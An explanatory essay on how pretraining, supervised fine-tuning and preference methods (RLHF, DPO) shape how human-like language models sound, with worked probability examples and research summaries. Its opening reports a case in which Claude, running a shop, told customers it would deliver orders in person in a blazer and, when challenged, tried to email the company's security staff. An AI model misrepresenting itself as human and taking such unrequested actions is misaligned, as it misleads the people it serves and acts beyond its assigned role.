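# Do next-token prediction and preference fine-tuning explain why language models sound human?

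## What needs explaining, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Such models power chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose writing is fluent and often hard to tell from a person's. Occasionally an assistant even writes about itself as though it were a person. In the spring of 2025, Claude's developer, Anthropic, let a version of it run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions described it as "a digital agent". On the morning of April 1, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model told customers that it would deliver their orders "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic doesn't know what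 triggered the episode.

The usual explanation for why language models sound human is that developers first train them to predict text that people wrote, then adjust them toward answers that people rate highly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the resulting outputs as "not just statistically likely, but also preferred from a human perspective". That description is about making models useful, but it is easily mistaken for an explanation of why they sound human. The usual explanation is surely right in part, but it treats "human-like" as a single property.

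### Four things "human-like" can mean

One meaning of "sounding human" is that a text's grammar and vocabulary match human writing. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measures this by using a program to count linguistic features in each text (first-person pronouns might be one) and calculating how far the model's frequencies are from the human ones. The result doesn't depend on whether any single text could fool a reader. A model could write paragraphs that each look fine and still overuse one construction across ten thousand of them.

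Passing for a person is a different matter, which the Turing test measures. A judge chats with a human and a machine and then says which is which. In tests that Jones and Bergen published in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human in 73% of comparisons. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) searched the transcripts for cues that separated the people from the machines. Short, casual replies that did not over-explain were the strongest sign of a human. Small typos and uneven punctuation also suggested a human but, somewhat surprisingly, natural, idiomatic phrasing suggested a machine.

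A model can also be human-like by responding as people do in psychology experiments, mistakes included. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of such experiments from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, participants press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't, and one participant pressed R for "seaplane". A model is human-like in this sense to the extent that it gives a high probability to the key the participant pressed, so a model that is always certain of the right answer does badly on "seaplane".

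Language models can also speak of themselves as human, with a body, a past or feelings. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). Claude models also write of distress at repeated harmful requests and of joy at finishing hard debugging. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such wording does not establish that the system feels anything, but leaves open whether some artificial system could be conscious. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) distinguishes the human tendency to see people in things from the human-like behavior of the system itself. Training acts on the system's behavior, but people had this tendency long before language models existed.

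A text or a model can have one of these properties without the others. An encyclopedia article matches human prose, since humans wrote it, but as a reply in a Turing test it would lead the judge to decide within a sentence or two that the respondent was a machine. A model that always describes itself as software could still predict which key the participant pressed.

### From raw text to assistant

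A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply ends.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually by far the largest. Developers run the model over a huge body of mostly human text and, at each position, slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to give the token that came next a higher probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the correct next token. Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more.

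The product is a base model, which continues documents. Lambert's example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, given the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and went on to John McCain, a senator from Arizona. This includes the answer, but the model has produced text that might plausibly follow in a document, perhaps a list of office-holders, and a document need not end once it has answered a question.

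All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts and the answers they want, then train the model to predict those answers token by token. The training goal is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different. For the 2006 prompt, an example answer might be a single sentence that names Bush and then ends. After enough examples like this, the model answers the question and then stops.

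Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model to the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

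Suppose the model gives two answers to the 2006 prompt, one with just Bush's name and the other a full sentence with his years in office. Both are correct, so the comparison can only teach the model about manner. If raters keep choosing the fuller answer, fuller answers become more likely even on prompts that no rater saw. Lambert notes that much of this feedback now comes from AI rather than people.

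In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the rater and checks whether the final answer is right. RLVR suits mathematics and code best, because the program can compare results or run tests, but a program could also check answers to the 2006 prompt by looking for "George W. Bush". It would give the same reward to a graceful sentence containing the name as to the name alone.

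Lambert's example of a finished model is Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same Llama base model with SFT, DPO and RLVR. Its reply begins "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006" and then gives the exact dates of his presidency. This clearly differs from the base model's output, but comparing the two shows only the total effect of post-training, and SFT alone might account for most of it.

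The same institute has published every step of training a more recent family of models, which shows how unequal the stages are. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, further training on long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RLVR. The larger reasoning model took about 56 days to train, roughly 47 for the base model and nine for post-training. The gap was wider for InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggests thinking of it as a way to unlock abilities the model already had. Developers have since shifted much more computing power to post-training, especially RLVR.

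The training stages have also become less distinct. Olmo 3's midtraining deliberately includes instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so its base model has already learned from assistant-style text. Anyone who compares a base model like this one with its post-trained version, and attributes the whole difference to assistant training, may underestimate the effect of that text.

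### The common explanation as four claims

Spelled out, the common explanation says this:

1. Pretraining on human text gives the model its human-like range.
2. Preference fine-tuning moves the model's outputs toward what raters find plausible.
3. That move makes the outputs more human-like.
4. No other cause is needed.

Claim 3 does not follow from claim 2 just because the raters are, or used to be, human. A rater picks the better answer, which need not be the one a person would have given. A friend asked who was president in 2006 would say "Bush". Tülu's reply is more informative and sounds less like a friend. Lambert's sample preference pair shows the same difference, although it is only a teaching example. Of its two explanations of why the sky is blue, the preferred one cites Rayleigh scattering, while the rejected one trails off with "it's basically just physics" and sounds more like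 somebody talking.

The criteria that developers give raters don't explain why language models sound human. Ouyang and colleagues wanted answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Their labelers scored overall quality and marked specific faults, such as invented facts, violent content or a tone unsuitable for a customer assistant. They weren't asked to judge whether a person might have written the answer. They also compared one model output with another, so their choices didn't directly measure how closely either resembled human writing.

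Claim 3 could still be true if people happen to prefer answers that sound human. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) looked at more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets. They measured human-like tone by, roughly, whether a text fits better after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said", and found that users preferred answers that were less human-like by this measure. They then used DPO to make a model's tone less human. Hasan and colleagues used DPO for the opposite purpose, favoring dialogues that scored high on their Turing-test cues, and people who chatted with a resulting model more often found it human-like. So preference training can make a model more or less human-like, depending on which answers are preferred in the comparisons. It may also increase human likeness in one sense and reduce it in another. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models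 predict people's responses in experiments less well than their base models do.

Claim 4 is the most ambitious, and it has obvious competing explanations. The example answers in SFT have their own style, whoever wrote them, and some developers also train for personality on purpose. *Lecture 13* of Lambert's course traces "character training", as an explicit stage of fine-tuning, to Anthropic's work in 2024. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the essay by Marks and colleagues, confirms that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and with empathy. It also calls this "far from the full story", because human-like behavior appears to be the default even where developers do nothing to instill it.

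Another problem with the phrase "trained to predict human text" is that it combines a goal, a body of data and a learned mechanism. The goal is a scoring rule that rewards giving high probability to the token that comes next. Nothing in this rule refers to humans, so the human quality has to come from the data. Developers could apply the same rule to chess records or weather station readings, and nobody would expect the resulting model to sound like a person.

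People are not very good at next-token prediction. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that they did worse at it than a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Yet people write more coherent prose than GPT-2 did, because a writer needs only one good continuation and doesn't have to spread probability over all the plausible ones, as good prediction requires.

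The mechanism is whatever the network has learned internally that lets it score well, and the training goal and data do not together determine what that is. Marks and colleagues point out that correctly continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some grasp of how multiplication works, so learning to predict text can produce more than a store of phrases, though it can produce that too. A model that writes "our ancestors" may be reproducing wording common in articles about evolution, or it may be writing in the voice of a human character, which is roughly what Marks and colleagues propose in their persona selection model. The same training on the same text could produce either mechanism. The two would lead to different behavior in situations the text never covered, so experiments can look for the difference there.

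## How next-token prediction makes a model's text resemble its source

Next-token prediction uses a scoring rule called the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a probability of 1% gives 4.61. Training lowers the average loss across positions. Only the probability of the actual next token counts, so giving a high probability to a different token doesn't reduce the loss, even if that token would have read just as well.

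Write p(x) for how often a continuation x follows some context in the text, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The average loss in that context is

loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits this into two parts:

loss = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The part that contains only p is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. Training can't reduce it, so it would remain even for a perfect model. The rest is the KL divergence from the text to the model, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Lowering the loss therefore means lowering this divergence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) sets this out in detail.

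At the lowest possible loss, the model gives each possible next token the probability with which it follows the preceding text in the source. Software can generate text by drawing each token at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so if the token probabilities are right, whole texts appear as often as they do in the source. The output of an ideal model trained on human text would therefore resemble a random sample of that text.

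### Four replies to one question

Suppose a corpus contains the question "Who was president in 2006?" many times. Half the replies are "Bush", 30% are "George W. Bush", 15% are "Bush, I think" and 5% are "Clinton", which is wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each reply as a single token. Here is what four different models would pay:

| Model | "Bush" | "George W. Bush" | "Bush, I think" | "Clinton" | Loss (nats) | KL divergence |
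|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.14 | 0 |
| Almost drops the error | 52.6% | 31.5% | 15.8% | 0.1% | 1.29 | 0.15 |
| Guesses uniformly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| Nearly always says "Bush" | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.32 | 1.18 |

The model that nearly always outputs "Bush" is right 99% of the time but has by far the highest loss, much higher than that of the uniform guesser, which is right only 75% of the time. The narrow model's loss is high because half the replies in the text are something other than "Bush", and its loss on each of those is 4.61 nats. A model that gave the rarer replies zero probability would have an infinite loss.

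Correcting the text also raises the loss. The second model in the table keeps the three right answers in proportion and makes "Clinton" very unlikely, which a user would surely welcome, but its loss is 1.29 rather than 1.14. To reach the minimum, a model has to give "Clinton" a probability of one in twenty. The same applies to typos, hedges and slang, so this training goal favors reproducing people's bad writing habits as well as their good ones.

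KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Next-token training uses the divergence from the text to the model, which is infinite for a model that outputs only "Bush" because the model leaves out other words that occur in the text. The divergence from that model to the text is just 0.69 nats, since everything the model outputs does occur in the text and this direction penalizes omissions only slightly.

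The loss doesn't measure whether a reply is true. A high probability means that a text is "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's words. Kelsey Piper gives an example in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, from a small text predictor that Piper ran on a laptop. Given a fragment asking who was president in 1880, it continued with completely made-up political history in the language of a history textbook. A larger model would get more of the facts right, since true statements are easier to predict when many documents repeat them, but the small model already sounded like a textbook without getting them right.

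### Why good prediction requires inferring who is writing

The 50/30/15/5 split is an average over many kinds of page. Suppose half the replies come from a quiz site, where 40% are "Bush", 58% "George W. Bush", 1% "Bush, I think" and 1% "Clinton". The other half come from a chat forum, where the shares for the same replies are 60%, 2%, 29% and 9%. Together they give the original split. A model that predicts this average on both sites can't get its loss below 1.14 nats, but one that distinguishes the two sites can get down to 0.87.

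The site is usually unlabeled, so the model must infer it from the preceding text. The ideal method is Bayesian. It weights each possible source by how well that source explains the text so far, then averages the sources' predictions using those weights. If the question is worded "who was prez in 06", and that wording is ten times as common on the forum, the forum becomes 91% likely as the source. The probability of the full name "George W. Bush" then falls from 30% to 7%.

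*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model whose training requires this inference. Each training sequence comes from a newly generated artificial language, and the model receives only the tokens. No language appears twice, so memorizing one doesn't help, and the model can reduce its loss only by inferring the current language's rules from the sequence. Inference is less necessary with human text because its sources recur, but a document's author, audience and setting are still mostly implicit.

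A model may have to infer a lot to predict a human author's text. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, gives the example of a transcript in which a physics student interviews an old professor. To predict the professor's answer well, a model needs some grasp of both physics and the professor, including how they talk and what they would bother to explain to a student. A good predictor should also reproduce the professor's mistakes.

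Some evidence suggests that current models learn a lot about authors. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was given the full text of 34 recent papers on language processing and named an author for 76% of them. When it was given only the title and abstract and asked who works on the problem, it named one for 53%, and with five keywords it named one for 12%. Much of its success therefore comes from knowing who works on what. The rise from 53% to 76% suggests that the model also uses something beyond the topic, perhaps style, though a full paper also reveals more about its topic than an abstract does. Opus 5.5 had also been trained as an assistant after pretraining, so the result doesn't isolate what pretraining contributed.

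This inference matters for human likeness because a pretrained model has no single voice. Its text resembles whichever part of the source the prompt most suggests, such as a legal brief or a teenager's forum post. The same ability could let it continue a text as a particular character.

### How closely real models match their source

The ideal model is out of reach, partly because the corpus is only a sample of the text that people might have written. Developers want a model to match that wider body of text, but they have only the corpus to train it on. A model that matched the corpus perfectly would assign zero probability to any passage the corpus doesn't contain, so it could only reproduce existing passages. Real models can assign sensible probabilities to sentences nobody has written before because they treat similar contexts similarly. It is hard to check how well those probabilities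 match the true probabilities of English, since nobody knows what the true ones are.

The true next-token probabilities can be known exactly for an artificial language. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) built one with 1,024 tokens in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using a fixed random formula to compute the probabilities for each token from the previous 16. They trained 10,000 small GPT models on it from scratch, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes between 32,000 and a million sequences. The models were large enough to represent the formula exactly, so any mismatch between their probabilities and the true ones had to come from the data or the training.

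The main measure was the chance that two independent draws from the same context match. This chance is 36.5% for the four replies above and 94% for the model that nearly always outputs "Bush". Dividing the model's figure by the language's gives a ratio above 1 when the model is too repetitive and below 1 when it is too varied.

Before training, the ratio averaged about 0.24, because an untrained network spreads its probability over almost everything. The trained models were still too varied with the smallest samples, but too concentrated over most of the range. They never matched the language exactly, and the smallest KL divergence measured across 150,000 contexts was 0.035 nats.

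A toy case in the same paper shows how a model can become too concentrated even though the loss penalizes narrowness. Three replies are equally likely, and a learner sees six examples, which happen to split 4–1–1. If it copies those shares, two of its replies will match half the time, whereas two replies from the source would match a third of the time. A different sample might favor a different reply, but any uneven split makes the learner more repetitive than its source. The effect comes from having too little data, and it shrinks as the data grow.

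Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's chance of agreement can differ from the source's by at most the square root of the KL divergence. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, for example, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. A model that is much narrower than its source must therefore have a loss well above the minimum, so when a model keeps giving the same few answers, it is hard to attribute this to next-token prediction itself.

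Another test with known probabilities found errors in the opposite direction. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, turned a collection of simple stories into a language in which each word depends only on the two words before it. They trained a small model on 100 million tokens and compared contexts that it had seen equally often. The more plausible next words a context had, the further the model's predictions were from the true probabilities. The model consistently gave some probability to words that never occur in that context, which made its text more random than the source.

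The two results are compatible. In the story language, most words are impossible after a given pair of words, so probability can leak to many impossible words. In the language Skobelev and colleagues used, every token is possible everywhere. They conclude that the direction of the error depends on the model and the data.

Ambiguous contexts are harder to learn because each training example shows only one of the possible next words. After "the cat sat on the", a reader might expect "mat", "floor" or "couch", but the model has to estimate their proportions from individual examples. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on the true probabilities instead of sampled words, its predictions improved a lot in ambiguous contexts but hardly changed in predictable ones.

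The gap also grew with ambiguity in real language models, though less clearly. The true probabilities were unavailable, so the base model OLMo-2 13B was used as a stand-in, and the gap measured how far the smaller OLMo-2 1B was from it. The larger model is itself an imperfect guide to English. If the pattern holds generally, models should be least faithful to their source where a writer has the most freedom, which is also where people differ most from one another.

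The best evidence that training on next-token prediction can reproduce human variety comes from surveys. Skobelev and colleagues described a demographic group to four small instruction-tuned models, asked them questions from three large opinion surveys, and compared the spread of their answers with that of real respondents. Three of the models varied far too little. Two answers from the same model agreed 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people in the group. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real respondents' answers, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio of model to human agreement was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

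With very little data, the results could get worse before they got better. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started with almost the right variety on the General Social Survey. Early in fine-tuning, its answers agreed with each other more than twice as often as people's did, but their variety then recovered. The models only had to choose among listed options, which is much easier than reproducing the variety of human prose.

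### Repetition loops and sampling temperature

The way software picks each token from the model's probabilities can change the text as much as a good deal of training would.

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. In the example, it would produce "Bush" every time and never "George W. Bush", even if the model had learned the proportions perfectly. In longer texts, greedy decoding tends to repeat itself, as in "I see I see I see". Aboulalaâ explains that a likely phrase, once generated, becomes part of the context and makes its own repetition more likely.

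The most probable text is very unlike a typical one, and the same is true of tosses of a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 tries. A typical series has around ten tails. Human writing likewise regularly includes mildly surprising words, and a text without them is recognizably odd even though each word was the most probable choice.

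Drawing tokens in proportion to their probabilities avoids this problem, but it exposes the model's errors. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens get 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token reply is then practically certain to contain at least one. The model has to continue from its own mistake, whereas during pretraining it only continued text from the corpus.

Developers therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing. The usual control is the temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

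q_T(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the four replies go from 50, 30, 15 and 5% to about 68, 25, 6 and 0.7%, and at T = 2 they become roughly 38, 29, 21 and 12%. As T approaches zero, the rule approaches greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude the least likely replies. "Nucleus" sampling with a threshold of 95% keeps the smallest set of most likely replies whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, so here it would keep the three right answers and drop "Clinton".

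The apparent gain in accuracy comes from removing an unlikely reply that happened to be wrong. Had the 5% reply been "Dubya", a correct but uncommon answer, the same settings would have removed it too. Temperature also can't change the order of the replies, so if a model wrongly ranks "Clinton" above "Bush, I think", no temperature will correct that. Skobelev and colleagues prove more generally that temperature can often give a model the same overall variety as its source, but reproduces the source's actual probabilities only if they are a power of the model's own.

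Sampling settings such as temperature do not change the model. A low temperature can make a base model's writing flat and uniform, and a reader who sees only the output might attribute this to training. Comparisons between models, or between a model and people, therefore need to hold the sampling settings fixed.

### Does "next-token predictor" describe how a model works?

People often say that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor, meaning that it can't really be thinking. Piper replies that the assistants people use have had a lot of further training. Scott Alexander rejects the "just" even for the predictive part, arguing in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the phrase confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it.

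The main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person adding numbers is thinking about arithmetic, not reproduction. Similarly, a model trained to predict text may simply be multiplying when it continues a worked solution.

Alexander supports this with work by Anthropic researchers on how Claude predicts line breaks, a pure next-token task. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line using spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to make comparisons, rather than using a rule of thumb about which words tend to end a line, as one might expect. Claude learned this method in training, although the loss did not specify it.

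Alexander goes further and says that people are predictors in the same sense, because brains learn by predicting what they will sense next. This claim depends on predictive coding, a theory of the brain, and Alexander grants that the parallel with next-token prediction is close but not exact. The objection doesn't depend on that claim, since the spirals are evidence about Claude regardless of how brains learn.

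A good reply to Alexander is that all of this is true but the label is still informative. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) borrow a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying the mind. One can ask what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, or how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Next-token prediction answers the first question, and an answer to that question can be useful without answers to the other two. For example, aerodynamics explains a lot about birds' wings even though species differ in how they flap and soar.

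Researchers have used the training goal to predict mistakes that would otherwise be baffling. A system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested this on GPT-4 with a simple cipher. The model decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Ku and colleagues report a similar effect in counting. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often than "29".

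Further training weakened the effect without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason through problems before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable ones. Both models are old, and newer ones may well count to 29 correctly. But if Alexander's argument is taken to mean that the training goal is irrelevant to a finished model's behavior, these results still count against it.

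A training goal can explain what training selected for. It explains why a base model reproduces rare replies and common errors, why it adapts to the apparent author, and why GPT-4 did better with 30 than with 29. It doesn't show what procedure the model learned, since no one could have deduced the spirals from the loss.

A low loss also doesn't determine what a model does with inputs unlike its training text. The loss is computed only on that text, so it puts no direct constraint on the model elsewhere, as *Stability as a Liability* (2026) points out. Alexander's example from evolution is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, using a brain that natural selection shaped for reproduction. A comparable case for a language model is a prompt that introduces the speaker as an AI and then asks about its childhood. The training text contains many people answering that question and very few programs,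 and a low loss on that text doesn't determine whether the model will answer more like a person or a program.

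## How preference fine-tuning reweights what the base model could say

Matching human text closely doesn't make a model a good assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to recognize the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers about it. Post-training therefore has to change how often the model gives each answer. A short formula specifies the change that the standard form of preference fine-tuning aims for.

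### From example answers to a reward score

SFT comes first and uses the same loss as pretraining, so it moves the model toward the proportions in the example answers. If every example gives a president's full name, the model will soon do so nearly every time. According to Lambert, the number of examples has grown from about 10,000 for InstructGPT to about a million for Tülu 3. Suppose SFT leaves the four replies at their earlier probabilities of 50% for "Bush", 30% for "George W. Bush", 15% for "Bush, I think" and 5% for "Clinton". Preference fine-tuning starts from this SFT model, which researchers call the reference model.

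A rater's comparison of two answers produces only a winner, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer x has a hidden score r(x), its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on their rewards:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Suppose "Bush" has a reward of 1, "George W. Bush" has 0.5, and "Clinton" and the hedge each have −1 because raters dislike a hedge as much as an error. "Bush" should then beat "George W. Bush" in 62% of comparisons and "Clinton" in 88%. Adding the same amount to all four rewards would leave these percentages unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter.

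Nobody can observe the rewards, so developers estimate them with a reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answer raters chose in each comparison has a high predicted probability of winning. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72% of the time (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). The Bradley-Terry model treats such disagreement as chance, but some raters may consistently prefer short answers and others full ones, and a single reward can't represent both groups.

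### The ideal result of reinforcement learning

If the only goal of reinforcement learning were a high average score from the reward model, the best model would output "Bush" every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because giving any probability to a second-best answer lowers the average.

The standard goal therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Write q₀(x) for the reference model's probability of an answer and q(x) for the tuned model's:

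goal = Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) log [q(x) / q₀(x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the tuned model to the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, an unchanged model scores 0.45 on this goal, a model that always outputs "Bush" scores 0.65, and the best possible score is 0.76.

To find the model that achieves it, consider each answer's reward minus its own share of the penalty, r(x) − β log [q(x) / q₀(x)]. This net score falls as the answer becomes more probable. If one answer had a higher net score than another, moving a little probability to it would improve the total. At the optimum, all the net scores must therefore equal the same constant c:

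r(x) − β log [q(x) / q₀(x)] = c

Solving for q(x) gives

q(x) = q₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of q₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 100%. In other words, the ideal tuned model multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which derives the same formula, describes this as "exponentially tilting" the original model by the reward.

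With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 7.39 for "Bush", 2.72 for "George W. Bush" and 0.14 for the other two. The table shows the result for this and other values of β:

| Reply | Reward | Before tuning | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bush" | 1 | 50% | 55.2% | 70.5% | 81.4% | 99.6% |
| "George W. Bush" | 0.5 | 30% | 30.0% | 25.7% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| "Bush, I think" | −1 | 15% | 11.1% | 2.9% | 0.45% | almost 0 |
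| "Clinton" | −1 | 5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.15% | almost 0 |

### Reweighting as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule, which we used earlier to treat the wording "who was prez in 06" as evidence for a chat forum, has the same form. It multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence, then rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues show that KL-penalized reinforcement learning works toward an update of this kind, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence.

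On this reading, the KL penalty makes the target an updated version of the original distribution instead of a single best answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that this accounts for the method's success. Maximizing reward without the penalty degrades the text, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. They grant that their account helps little in choosing settings such as β.

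β determines how much the evidence counts. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is exp(r) squared, as if every rating had been counted twice. At β = 0.1, it is as if every rating had been counted ten times. Ordinary Bayesian updating counts the same evidence only once. The formula has the form of a Bayesian update, but the developer chooses β and so decides how far the model moves.

### How DPO reaches the same target

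DPO uses the formula in reverse. If a tuned model is ideal for some set of rewards, its probabilities reveal what those rewards were:

r(x) = β log [q(x) / q₀(x)] + β log Z

For real text, Z is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, and Z cancels because it is the same for all answers to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore treat β log [q(x) / q₀(x)] as the reward and fit the language model directly to the raters' choices.

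In the β = 0.5 column, this implied reward is 0.24 for "Bush" and −1.76 for "Clinton". The difference is 2, which again gives "Bush" an 88% chance of being preferred. With DPO, the language model doesn't have to write new answers during training. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a larger adjustment when the rejected answer has the higher implied reward.

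With limited data, DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. Its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls proportionally more. If "Bush" fell from 50% to 40% while "Clinton" fell from 5% to 0.01%, the loss on that pair would improve, and the remaining probability would go to other replies, perhaps ones that nobody had compared. Some developers add an ordinary next-token loss on the preferred answers to prevent this. But *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reported that, in tests on two Cohere models, raising the probability of preferred answers didn't reliably produce better new answers and sometimes produced worse ones.

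### What the tuned model keeps and what it loses

The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero. Very rare answers are also hard to make common. Suppose the reference model gives the answer "the forty-third president" once in a million times. To make this as common as "Bush" at β = 0.5, its reward would have to be 6.6 higher than that of "Bush", so it would have to be preferred in 99.9% of comparisons between the two. The tuned model therefore gets its possible answers from the reference model, which learned most of them from human text. This supports the first claim in the common explanation, that human-like range comes from pretraining.

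The reference model also affects the proportions. "Bush, I think" was three times as common as "Clinton" before tuning, and since raters like them equally, it remains three times as common at every value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty can't correct such an imbalance between equally good answers.

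Preference fine-tuning no longer trains the model to match the spread of human replies. At β = 0.5, the chance that two of the model's replies agree rises from 36.5% to about 70%. Its average loss on the original human replies would be 1.75 nats, compared with 1.14 for a perfect match and 1.39 for guessing uniformly among the four replies. It would therefore predict what people say less well than uniform guessing. This may partly explain why Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at predicting people's responses. A reader couldn't notice the problem from a single reply, because almost everything the tuned model says is something people often say.

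GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this loss of variety follows from the training goal itself, however well the training works. The ratio of two answers' probabilities changes exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If β is 0.001, a reward gap of just 0.01, equivalent to winning 50.25% of comparisons, multiplies that ratio by about 22,000. As a remedy, they raise the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, until all good answers are equally probable in the target distribution. They report more varied output with no loss of quality. The remedy doesn't restore human proportions, though, since people don't give all good answers equally often.

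### Preference collapse

Loss of variety matters most on questions of taste, where the less popular answer isn't a mistake. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" for the extreme case where a tuned model practically ignores a minority's preferences. They trace this collapse to the reference model and show that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

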